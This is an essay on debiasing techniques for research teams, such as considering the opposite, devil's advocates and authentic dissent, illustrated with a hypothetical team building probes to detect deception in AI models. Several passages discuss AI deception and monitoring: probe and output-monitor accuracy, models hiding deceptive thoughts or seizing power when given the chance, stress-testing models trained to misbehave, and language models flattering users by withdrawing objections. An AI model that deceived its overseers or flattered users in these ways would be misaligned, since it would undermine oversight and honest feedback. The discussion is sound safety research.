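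This prompt targets motivated reasoning, which *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) described among people with strong opinions on social issues. Listing contrary reasons may not correct this bias, because a person can list several honest doubts about her belief and still judge the next study that supports it more leniently than one that opposes it.

Psychologists measure the double standard by changing a result and keeping everything else the same. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined experiments on political bias and found an average effect of r = 0.245, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between groups. Liberals and conservatives did not differ in how biased they were. The analysis included only studies in which people on both sides judged virtually identical information that either suited their politics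 or did not (*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, 2019). A researcher can try a small version of this experiment on herself by imagining her study with the opposite result.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments to test whether prompting people to consider the opposite reduces bias. In one, people judged new evidence on social issues. In the other, they tested their impressions of somebody's personality, a task in which people may look mainly for signs that the impression is right. In both experiments, the researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. For comparison, they also tried telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

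In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did. If participants had only been trying to please the experimenter, the instruction should have worked at least as well, because it made plain what the experimenter hoped to see. It probably did less because most people think they are already being fair, whereas a question about a particular opposite result gives them something specific to do.

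The version that relied on materials is useful for a team because nobody has to remember to be suspicious. The probe team could add a column beside each result in its lab notes, headed "what we would have written if the result had been the opposite".

It is uncertain from the replications how well considering the opposite works. Guess and Coppock (2020) exactly replicated the 1979 study, but that study described the bias and did not test a remedy. The prompt from *Reasons for Confidence* has had a closer retest, with mixed results.

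### What one does not know

A researcher can weigh all her evidence fairly and still be overconfident because she forgets how much is missing. In *Known Unknowns* (2017), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to list missing information before stating their confidence, and compared this with a prompt adapted from Koriat and colleagues.

In one experiment, 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four options each. One group wrote two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right. A second group wrote two things they didn't know that would have helped them choose. The third group just answered the questions.

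| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for a rejected option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Both prompts narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, though the reduction was only marginally significant for the reasons prompt. They seem to have worked in different ways. People who argued for a rejected option got more answers right, perhaps because some noticed that it was better and switched. People who listed missing information became less confident, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

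In a further experiment, with 250 people and two-option questions, the reasons prompt lowered confidence slightly, from 68.0% to 66.0%, but did not significantly change accuracy or overconfidence. In the earlier experiment, it had improved accuracy but not confidence. Listing missing information cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. However, the direct comparison between the two prompts was not significant, so this experiment does not establish that one reduces overconfidence more than the other.

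Listing missing information also seemed to lower confidence mainly where it was too high. On topics where people were normally overconfident, their overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8, while there was little change on other topics. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of topic was only marginal. If the difference is real, it would answer the worry that a prompt makes people doubt good plans as much as bad ones, a question the premortem studies could not settle.

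Walters and colleagues expect their prompt to work only for people who know enough to recognise what they are missing. An analyst can notice that she has no information about a country's uranium only if she knows that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. The probe team can probably list the technical gaps in its case, such as whether the largest models represent deception the way smaller ones do. But if its members have never worked at an AI company, they may not know what to ask about how a company decides to delay a release.

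In the experiment with four options, the "opposite" that participants argued for could be any of the three options they had rejected. The psychologists Edward Hirt and Keith Markman had argued in 1995 that considering any plausible alternative can correct a judgement, not just the exact opposite. This helps when testing a research agenda, because a team can quickly think of evidence for a definite alternative such as "a monitor that reads only outputs will catch the same cases". The exact opposite, "our tool will not lower the risk", is vague and suggests few reasons.

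### How many reasons to ask for

Listing ten reasons against an agenda, rather than two, can leave people more convinced of it than before. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. The usual remedy is to think of ways things could have turned out differently.

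In their second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely one side had been to win. Students who did not know the outcome said 48% on average. Among those who knew that this side had won, the average was 58% for students who listed nothing, 54% for those who first listed two ways the other side could have won, and 68% for those who had to list ten.

Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the median rating was 3 for two thoughts and 6 for ten. Students who struggled to find a seventh or eighth way for the Gurkhas to win presumably concluded that there weren't many. The harder students found the task, the more likely they thought the actual outcome had been (a correlation of 0.78).

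*Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* supports this account. People who contracted their brow muscles while they considered other outcomes also rated the known outcome as more likely. A furrowed brow adds a feeling of effort but no arguments, so the feeling itself seems to matter.

The same thing could happen when people think about the future. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) propose that thinking of twelve ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed, because twelve are hard to think of. A leader who asks for twelve objections to the agenda may therefore make the team more optimistic about it.

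On present evidence, the best choice is to ask for two or three reasons against a belief. Each reason counts against the belief, but the effort of finding it makes the belief look safer. The first two or three come easily, while later ones tend to be weaker and take more and more effort. In the experiments that reduced overconfidence or anchoring, people usually gave only a few reasons. Koriat and colleagues asked for one in their second experiment, Walters and colleagues asked for two, and the car experts, who had no quota, gave about two on average. None of these studies compared three reasons with five or six, so we don't know when a list becomes too long.

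Asking for two reasons does not guarantee success either. The 54% given by students who listed two thoughts did not differ significantly from the 58% given by those who listed none. Each group had only about twenty students, and all of them were judging a war they had just read about and had no stake in.

Difficulty finding objections to a claim is sometimes evidence that the claim is right. If a well-informed critic looks hard for a second flaw in a proof and finds none, the proof is probably in good shape. But almost anyone would struggle to list ten objections to almost any claim, so struggling to do so is very weak evidence for any particular claim.

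People can also learn to interpret the difficulty of thinking of alternatives in another way. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports two studies in which people listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was in the opposite direction. A probe team member who runs out of objections to the step about developers should remember that she has never worked for a developer, so she may not know enough to think of more.

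A team that wants a longer list can ask five people for two reasons each, which gives it up to ten without anyone straining to think of the last few. This strain may also be a weakness of long premortems, although Klein's procedure sets no quota.

### Whether committed people just argue back

Someone who has spent five years on an agenda may try to refute an objection rather than consider whether it is right. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argued in 2006 that people with strong political views work hard to refute arguments against those views but accept supporting arguments uncritically. If researchers do the same, listing contrary reasons could do harm, because a researcher who writes three objections and refutes each one will feel that her agenda has survived a test.

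Most of the encouraging experiments cannot answer this objection, because no participant's career depended on a question about the Sabines or the price of an old Opel. Even so, some of the quiz-takers wrote reasons for their answers when told to contradict them, and people with more at stake would presumably find that harder to resist.

The best evidence against the objection comes from Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiment on social issues, where the prompt reduced bias even though people often hold firm views on such questions. Later work also suggests that people rarely harden their views as much as the objection implies. Guess and Coppock's three large survey experiments found no sign that contrary information pushed people further towards their original views. The essay *The Fairest Test* describes experiments in which researchers tailored counterarguments to issues that each participant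 cared about deeply. Mildly worded counterarguments made participants less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme.

That last contrast gives some reason for hope about prompts that people put to themselves, since a researcher is unlikely to insult her own work. But unlike a participant who reads somebody else's argument, she chooses the objections herself, and she can pick ones she already knows how to answer.

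The objection seems to be a better reason to change how people use the prompt than to abandon it. Each team member can write two or three contrary reasons and revise her probability, but she should wait until another day to rebut them, because the danger comes from the rebuttal. If the rebuttal moves her probability all the way back, she should be able to point to a fact she hadn't considered when she revised it. A colleague can also ask which reason she would least like to see in a hostile review. If she already has an answer to every reason, she has probably picked reasons that are easy to rebut.

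### A detector with 90% accuracy

Suppose that a paper reports that a probe, much like the probe team's, told deceptive statements from honest ones with 90% accuracy. The test used 400 statements from a current model, half of them deceptive, and the paper did not try any other method. The probe team reads this as support for its agenda. (The paper and all the numbers that follow are invented.)

A high score for a cheaper method would hurt the team most, even more than a low score for the probe, because the third step of the team's impact case is that its tool beats cheaper methods. So the team imagines that the same paper also tested a cheap monitor that reads only the model's output, and that the monitor reached 92%.

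Its members would object that two percentage points is only eight statements out of 400. They would also point out that the experimenters had told the model to lie, so the lies may have been obvious from the text, and that half of the statements were deceptive, whereas deception in real use would presumably be rare.

The last two complaints also apply to the paper that the team welcomed. If the lies were obvious, the probe's 90% is less impressive too. The complaint about rarity is even more damaging. Suppose that one output in a thousand is deceptive and that the probe misclassifies 10% of deceptive outputs and 10% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,990 honest ones, or 111 false alarms for every deceptive output it caught. The complaint about sample size is a fair reason not to say that the monitor is better, but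 it also means that a similar lead for the probe would have shown very little.

Some difference in treatment would be reasonable. If the team already had strong evidence that output monitors miss most deception, a score of 92% would be surprising, and surprising results are more often due to mistakes, so the team would have reason to check it again. But the surprise doesn't affect how realistic the test statements are. The team can judge a paper's methods separately from its results if one member removes the scores and the others assess the methods before seeing the scores.

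The team then asks which of its four steps the 90% figure bears on. It is some evidence for the first step, that the tool finds the right signal in current models, provided that the examples separate deception from mere falsehood. It is almost no evidence about far more capable models, and no evidence that the tool beats cheaper methods, because the paper includes no tests of them. For the step in which a developer acts on a warning, only the false alarms are relevant, and they weaken the team's case.

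Suppose the team raises the first probability from 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves the others alone. The product rises from 0.06 to 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.07. The team says it would also have cut the third probability from 0.4 to 0.2 if the monitor had scored 92%, for a product of 0.035.

If a match would lower the team's probability, the opposite result must raise it, because the present 0.4 has to be the average of the probabilities the team would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If the team thinks the monitor is equally likely to match the probe or fall clearly behind, and a match would lower the probability to 0.2, then a clear win for the probe must raise it to 0.6, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The product would then be 0.105.

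The paper moved the team's estimate by 0.01, while the missing comparison would move it by 0.035, up or down. The team might reply that a comparison on current models is weak evidence about the far more capable models in its third step. That is a fair point, but the 90% gave no support to the second step for the same reason. If the paper's 400 statements are public, the team could run an output monitor on them within days.

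## Assigning a devil's advocate or finding a real dissenter

A researcher who lists reasons against her own agenda can pick ones she already knows how to answer. Another person may raise an objection she would never have chosen, or refuse to accept her reply. How much this helps depends on who the critic is, whether the critic believes the criticism, whether the team knows that, and what the critic can do if the team ignores the criticism.

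The Catholic Church has tried both an assigned devil's advocate and a real dissenter. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who has long studied dissent in juries and businesses, tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In 1587 the Church began to use a devil's advocate, whose job was to argue against each candidate for sainthood. He might claim, for example, that all the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Hitchens clearly believed his argument, but the Church made the decision and concluded that what he said was irrelevant.

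A research team can similarly ask a supporter of its agenda to attack it for an afternoon, look for a colleague who really doubts part of it, or bring in somebody from outside. The team can also choose how much power to give the critic. The critic might get only a hearing, or might also have the right to see failed experiments, receive a written answer, or publish the criticism, but few teams would grant a veto.

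### A devil's advocate compared with no challenge

Management researchers have run most of the experiments on assigned critics. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counts 52 studies since 1969, most of which compare some of the following methods.

| Method | What the group hears | The probe team's version |
|---|---|---|
| Expert approach | A recommendation that nobody challenges | The leader presents the impact case, and the team plans its year around it |
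| Consensus | Everyone's views, until all can accept one plan | The team talks until nobody objects |
| Devil's advocacy | A recommendation and a criticism of it | One member attacks the claim that the tool beats cheaper methods |
| Dialectical inquiry | A recommendation and a rival plan based on different assumptions | One member argues that the team should build output monitors instead |

In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, but dialectical inquiry did not on ill-structured tasks, which have no agreed method and no obvious right answer. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his result as showing that people made better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate. Making an impact case is a very ill-structured task, so on this evidence the probe team should start with criticism of its plan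 rather than a debate between two plans.

A later experiment had similar results. In Valacich and Schwenk's (1995) *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, groups solved a case problem. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than those that used dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.

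However, it is still uncertain which of the two conflict methods works better. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business simulation, and dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Fjermestad notes that the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies involved practising managers, whereas the experiments involved mostly students.

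Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, tested middle managers whose careers were advancing fast. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported re-examining their own assumptions more. The two methods did equally well. With practice, the managers made better decisions in less time and reacted more favourably to the process, so a team that finds its first session awkward should probably try another before giving up.

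Groups that worked by consensus seem to have made poor use of what their members knew. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's recommendations with those its members had produced alone. The groups that used conflict did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. If the probe team talks until everyone is comfortable, it may end up with roughly the plan a typical member would have written alone.

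These methods also had a social drawback. The managers who used them were less willing to accept their group's decision than members of consensus groups were. In an earlier experiment that Schweiger and colleagues published in 1986, people in the conflict groups were also less keen to go on working together. This matters more for the probe team, whose members have to share a laboratory until their grant ends, than for people who meet for one afternoon. Lower acceptance can be healthy, though, if the decision deserves doubt. The groups that liked their decisions more had made worse ones, so a leader can't judge a session by how satisfied people are when they leave.

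Fjermestad points out that the experiments leave out leadership, which is plainly involved in the field studies. This matters for research teams because the doctoral student on the probe team offends her own leader when she attacks a plan, rather than a stranger as in an experiment, and may therefore choose gentler objections.

### The same words from someone who means them

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested one. In her first study, which she began with three graduate students at Berkeley in 1998, groups of four discussed a personal injury case. They sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. Each participant chose the victim's compensation for pain and suffering from eight ranges, from $1 to $75,000 at the lowest to over $525,000 at the highest. Nemeth had picked a case in which people favour low compensation,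 and every participant chose an amount below $150,000.

Participants read scripted messages that appeared to come from the other three members of their group. Two of these members always seemed to agree with the participant. The remaining member also agreed in one condition, argued for high compensation out of conviction in another, and did so in a third because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for high compensation had the same wording in both conditions.

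Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and recorded whether each was the participant's own or paraphrased from the reading, and whether it favoured the participant's side. People who faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly. People who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position. They had apparently treated the exercise as practice in answering objections.

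Listeners may dismiss a devil's advocate because they don't know what she really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, using a management problem that groups discussed for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same scripted dissent every time, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. When she was the devil's advocate, participants knew that she disagreed with her lines, knew that she agreed with them, or didn't know her view. They then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could.

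Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones on a measure that combined quantity and quality. Surprisingly, the devil's advocate did not have this effect even when everyone knew she believed what she was arguing. She held the same view as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, but the experimenter's request that she play the role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

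Suppose a member of the probe team says she doubts that developers will act on the tool's warnings, and the leader replies, "Good, you can be our devil's advocate." He means to encourage her, but his reply lets everyone else treat her objection as a role she is playing. He would do better to say that she disagrees with the plan and ask her to explain why.

Nemeth's strong prior opinion calls for some caution about her results, although a fixed script left her little room to favour one side. A more serious limit is that she and her colleagues measured thoughts and solutions, not whether decisions were correct. The right compensation for pain and suffering is not a matter of fact, so nobody can say whether the people who thought more evenly also judged better. A good devil's advocate would answer replies, which the scripted dissenter couldn't do.

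Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with an expert recommendation that nobody challenged, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter. Both results could be right, because a devil's advocate could easily be better than no critic and worse than a real dissenter.

That doesn't remove all the tension, since a devil's advocate seemed to do very little good in the experiment by Nemeth and colleagues. The remaining tension may come from differences in what the critics did. In one of Schwenk's own experiments, *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), people working on a company's strategy received the devil's advocate's criticism in writing or on video. They couldn't argue with the critic, and the critic's sincerity presumably mattered less than the quality of the criticism, because it helps to learn of a specific flaw in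 a plan whoever points it out. Sincerity may matter more when the critic's job is to make people reopen a question they consider closed.

### Teams whose members already agree

People presumably join the probe team because they think probes can detect deception. Two experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is least useful in such a group.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all the members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from seeking mainly information that supported the option they preferred, and the groups' confidence helped to explain why.

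Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied whether groups kept investing in a losing course. Participants first stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. Some groups also had one member play devil's advocate. Over several decisions, this escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

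So the formal role seems to have helped where there was already some disagreement to bring out. Perhaps it made arguing a normal part of the meeting, so the member in the minority didn't have to start the argument alone. Less escalation is not always better, since a project that is losing today may still be the best one available. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups behaved rationally. But if the result carries over to research, a team hired for its shared agenda needs someone who disagrees, and can't fix the problem by assigning a devil's advocate.

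A team may already have a real dissenter. People who share an agenda can still disagree about the steps in its impact case, and they may not notice because they discuss each step until they settle on a single number. Nemeth tells Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. A team should therefore collect everyone's view before discussion begins, as the experimenters did when they formed their groups.

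Suppose the five members of the probe team each write down a probability for every step, without talking to one another. The numbers are invented, and their averages match the ones the team used in its impact case.

| Step | Leader | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C | Student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the right signal in current models | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
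| 2. Still works on far more capable models | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Beats cheaper methods | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4. A developer acts on its warning | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The team's estimate of 0.06 hid a twentyfold difference between the leader and Engineer C. Engineer C used to build output monitors and thinks they will catch nearly everything a probe can. The student still has the doubt about developers that she kept to herself in the kickoff meeting. Both believe in the agenda enough to work on it, and each is a real dissenter about one step. The leader can now ask them to explain their numbers, which is easier for them than volunteering an objection. If the team also wants a devil's advocate, someone else should take that role, so that nobody mistakes Engineer C's opinion for an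 act.

De Dreu and Weingart give a reason to value such differences. They cite research in which team members whose recommendations were unrelated or opposed added more to a team than members who kept recommending the same thing, because the repeated recommendations were redundant. But they also warn that the benefit of disagreement is quickly lost as conflict becomes more intense. It will probably help to keep the discussion on the step, and on what Engineer C saw output monitors do, rather than on whether she is committed to the project.

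Sometimes the private numbers will be close together because everyone came from the same laboratory and read the same papers. The team then has to look for dissent elsewhere, from a single reviewer, public criticism of its whole field, or opponents who will run a joint study.

### Written contrary memos

A team that can't find a dissenter can at least make the assigned role more demanding. In the same interview, Nemeth describes how an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, does this. After the firm has researched a stock and decided to buy it, someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then has to defend that case under questioning. Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", and about as close as a group can get without an actual dissenter.

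That is a generous assessment, given that her own experiments found so little benefit in role-playing, and she offers no evidence that the memos improved the firm's returns. But the practice could work differently from an ordinary devil's advocate. Her experiments measured how an assigned critic affects listeners, while a memo could also change its writer, who has to spend days on the contrary case and may come to believe some of it. Colleagues would then be hearing objections that the writer at least partly believes.

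The probe team's leader, who has the highest numbers in the table, would be the most useful person to write such a memo. Arguing that output monitors make probes unnecessary would require him to read evidence he has had little reason to read, and his colleagues would notice if he gave a lower number afterwards. He should develop two or three objections in depth instead of filling pages with weak ones, and he should write the memo before the team commits itself. Finchwood's writers work after the firm has made its decision but presumably before it has spent the money. A research team that has already hired three people and announced its agenda would find it much harder to withdraw.

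### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

A larger organisation can employ critics permanently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for ways the company's safety work could fail. The team's original remit was to attack Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations and to prove to the company, if it was true, that its alignment strategies would not work and would have to change substantially.

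Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, calls it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the company's evaluations and build its safeguards (*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, 2024). Anthropic had just added a rule to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, requiring the company to ask internal teams for feedback on its reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Hubinger's team was responsible for that review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

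The team was therefore guaranteed a hearing but had no veto. The company it criticises also pays its salaries. But the team can see more than most outsiders can. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it removed some text from the public version but shared that text with the team and with its technical staff more broadly.

It's unclear whether such critics count as authentic dissenters by Nemeth's standard. Their employer asked them to find fault, so colleagues might discount what they say as part of the job, even when the critics believe it. But besides making arguments, the team deliberately produces models that misbehave and tests whether standard safety training corrects them. In one project, it didn't. Colleagues can dismiss a professional sceptic's objection more easily than evidence that a model still misbehaves after the company's own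 safety training.

Some evidence of the team's influence is public. Anthropic (2025) asked the team and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews. The report's writers replied that they largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern, and saw many ways to improve the report and the safeguards. They listed some of these in an appendix. Anthropic explained that, because the issue was timely, it published the report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

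So the criticism reached the people responsible, and they publicly conceded much of it. It is harder to tell whether it changed what the company did. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would have relied on such a report. The exercise therefore could not show whether a critical review would stop or delay a release, and it is easier to agree with criticism when nothing depends on it.

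A smaller team could copy one feature of these reviews by letting an outsider read internal criticism in draft. METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the internal team's review of the 2025 report, and METR (2026) received a draft of that team's review of the Opus 4.6 report. An outsider who has seen the draft might notice if the harshest parts disappear before publication. The probe team could get some of the same protection by having its critic send her report to an outside adviser and the leader at the same time.

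### Language models as critics

A language model is the easiest critic to find. It will return objections to a forty-page impact case within minutes, at any hour, and the student can consult it without offending anybody.

Nemeth's experiments give a reason to doubt that this will change many minds. Her participants read text on a screen, and the same sentences affected them differently depending on whether they thought the writer was sincere. A model told to attack an agenda is much like an assigned devil's advocate, and its readers know it was told to. Nemeth tested people's reactions to other people, so it is a guess that her result extends to machines. If it does, the probe team could read a page of excellent objections and come away mainly with better arguments for what it already believed.

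Language models' tendency to agree with their users makes this worse. It arises partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people like agreement. If a researcher pushes back with a weak argument, the model may withdraw its objection, and she may then count the objection as answered. Engineer C would not have given way, and Nemeth thinks such persistence is part of what makes a real dissenter effective. Asking the model to be ruthless doesn't solve the problem, because it may then criticize every plan severely, which doesn't help her choose between them.

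The probe team can check for both faults. It can show the model the impact case in two separate conversations, once as the team's own work and once as a rival's, and compare the objections. If the rival's version draws much harsher criticism, the model softened its criticism of the team's version. The team can also ask for the strongest case against the opposite claim, that output monitors make probes unnecessary. If that case sounds just as persuasive, the team has learned that the model can argue fluently but has learned little about probes.

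Some objections can be checked whether or not the objector believes them. If a model's objection is that nearly all the training examples came from models playing a role, someone can count those examples in the dataset. The team should ask for objections that name something it can look up or measure, and ignore the model's overall assessment of the agenda. A model that can write and run code can also compare the probe with a simple output monitor on public data. A team member must check the work, but the result would count as much as if a person had run the comparison.

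The team can test whether the model's objections affect its members' decisions by recording everyone's probabilities before they read the objections and again a week later. If the probabilities never change over several rounds, the team is using the model for reassurance. If they change often, somebody should check whether the objections behind the changes were true.

### A brief for the probe team's critic

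The team decides to focus on the third step, the claim that its tool beats cheaper methods, because its members disagree about that most. Engineer C can explain her doubts at the next meeting, but she reports to the leader and would be criticising her own job. So the team also hires an engineer from another organisation who builds output monitors and has said publicly that probes add little to them. She also has a stake in the answer, but the team knows what it is. The team sends her the following brief.

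1. **The claim.** We say that our tool will catch deception that cheaper methods miss, on models far more capable than today's. We give this a probability of 0.4, assuming that the tool works on those models. Please write down your own number before you read our reasons.
2. **Your position.** We asked you because you think we are wrong. Please argue only what you believe. If you come to agree with us on some point, tell us.
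3. **Access.** You can see our impact case, our data, the tool, and our notes on experiments that failed. You can question any member of the team without the leader present.
4. **What we want.** Give us your two or three most serious objections, in no more than four pages. For each one, tell us what evidence would change your mind and how far it would lower our number if you are right.
5. **Our reply.** Within two weeks we will answer each objection in writing. We will accept it, propose a way to test it, or reject it and give a fact that you had not taken into account. You can add a final response, which we will not edit.
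6. **Who reads it.** Your report goes to our outside adviser on the same day as it goes to us. You may publish it after we have replied.
7. **Payment.** We will pay you for four days' work, whatever you conclude.

Nobody has tested this brief as a whole. The request for sincere argument is based on Nemeth's experiments, and the limit of two or three objections is based on research on how people react to long lists. The rules on access and replies are meant to make the critic hard to ignore even though she has no vote. When the team meets to discuss the report, the leader will argue the critic's side against Engineer A, who has the second-highest estimate. Everyone will know the leader is acting, but the critic will be there to correct him if he argues her case too weakly.

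## Inviting outside criticism: the dispute over interpretability

The engineer hired by the probe team will criticise one step of one team's impact case. The best-documented public dispute over an alignment agenda was about the case for a whole field, interpretability, and mainly its mechanistic branch. Researchers in that branch study a network's smallest components to work out which algorithms it has learned. An advocate listed the field's possible benefits in 2022, a critic rejected almost all of them in 2023, and experiments have since tested part of their disagreement.

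### Nineteen arguments for interpretability

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would lower the risk from AI. He worked at Anthropic then and now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He spent one to three hours on the list and warned that its entries overlapped.

One entry, auditing for deception, is close to the probe team's approach. Researchers would look inside a finished model for signs that it is deceiving people. Nanda thought this would be much easier than checking everything about a model, and might be possible just by examining random parts of it and working out what they do.

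Another entry is predicting future systems. Researchers who understand how models work might find principles, like scientific laws, that still hold as models grow. Nanda's example was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Models acquire induction heads abruptly during training, which suggests other abilities could also appear suddenly.

In a more exotic entry, "microscope AI", developers would train a system to do a complex task but never deploy it. They would study how it does the task, then do the task themselves.

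A small discussion group rated all 19 arguments, ranking auditing for deception second, predicting future systems seventh and microscope AI seventeenth. Nanda told readers not to take these quick scores seriously. He was more interested in a disagreement about deception. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how its internal thoughts look, so even a very clever deceptive model wouldn't know how to hide them. Others suspected that a model could learn to act on old habits of thought, without any deceptive thinking when it acts.

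### Going through the list

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) objected to Nanda's entries one by one. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who posts under his first name, had taught interpretability and steered many students towards it. After he gave a talk on the field, someone asked him what the point of it was, and he struggled to answer.

A few objections recur throughout, most often that some other kind of work serves the same goal more directly. For example, Nanda had suggested that rival developers would trust each other more if they could interpret each other's systems. Charbel-Raphaël replied that anyone who wants coordination should work on governance, and that a public statement on AI risk had already done more for coordination than interpretability probably ever would.

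Comparing each of the nineteen arguments with the best alternative for its purpose is a good way to attack a long list, because the arguments look more impressive together than they do one by one. The method is a little unfair to general tools, though, since a technique that comes second at ten jobs may still be worth developing. The critic later granted that interpretability could help a bit with several goals at once.

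Charbel-Raphaël mainly criticized auditing for deception. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, and on Charbel-Raphaël's reading only the top two would help against a deceptive model, while the field had reached the second from the bottom. He also argued that there might be no deceptive thought to find. He quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which need not have any plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power might have no plan to do so, but might still do it when the chance came.

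He was equally doubtful about listing every concept inside a model and checking for dangerous ones. If a component responds to pictures of guns, the model may simply be good at recognising guns. A component that responds to lies raises the same problem, because a model has to represent lying to understand a story about a liar.

He thought that other methods would find deception first. Researchers could question a model, read its written reasoning, or build small models designed to deceive. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone.

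He used Nanda's example to argue against relying on interpretability to predict future systems. Researchers had noticed the sudden improvement by measuring performance during training, and interpretability explained it only afterwards. He thought the latest conference papers were a better guide to what was coming. He also argued that a microscope AI capable of real discoveries would probably have to run experiments, so it could not remain a passive object of study.

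Much of the post concerns opportunity cost. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël wanted more people to work on tests for dangerous capabilities, technical questions in AI governance, adversarial training and public explanation. But he said he wouldn't argue much for these alternatives, so readers got detailed objections to interpretability and only a brief recommendation of the other work.

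He also admitted to overstating his claims on purpose so that people would dispute them. However, he had not criticized anyone without warning, and he thanked several researchers, including Nanda, for their feedback.

### The replies

In the comments on Charbel-Raphaël's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo called the whole approach the wrong type of reasoning for novel science, because big breakthroughs open up uses that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and that they should look for investigations that give useful feedback now. Interpretability seemed to him the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning.

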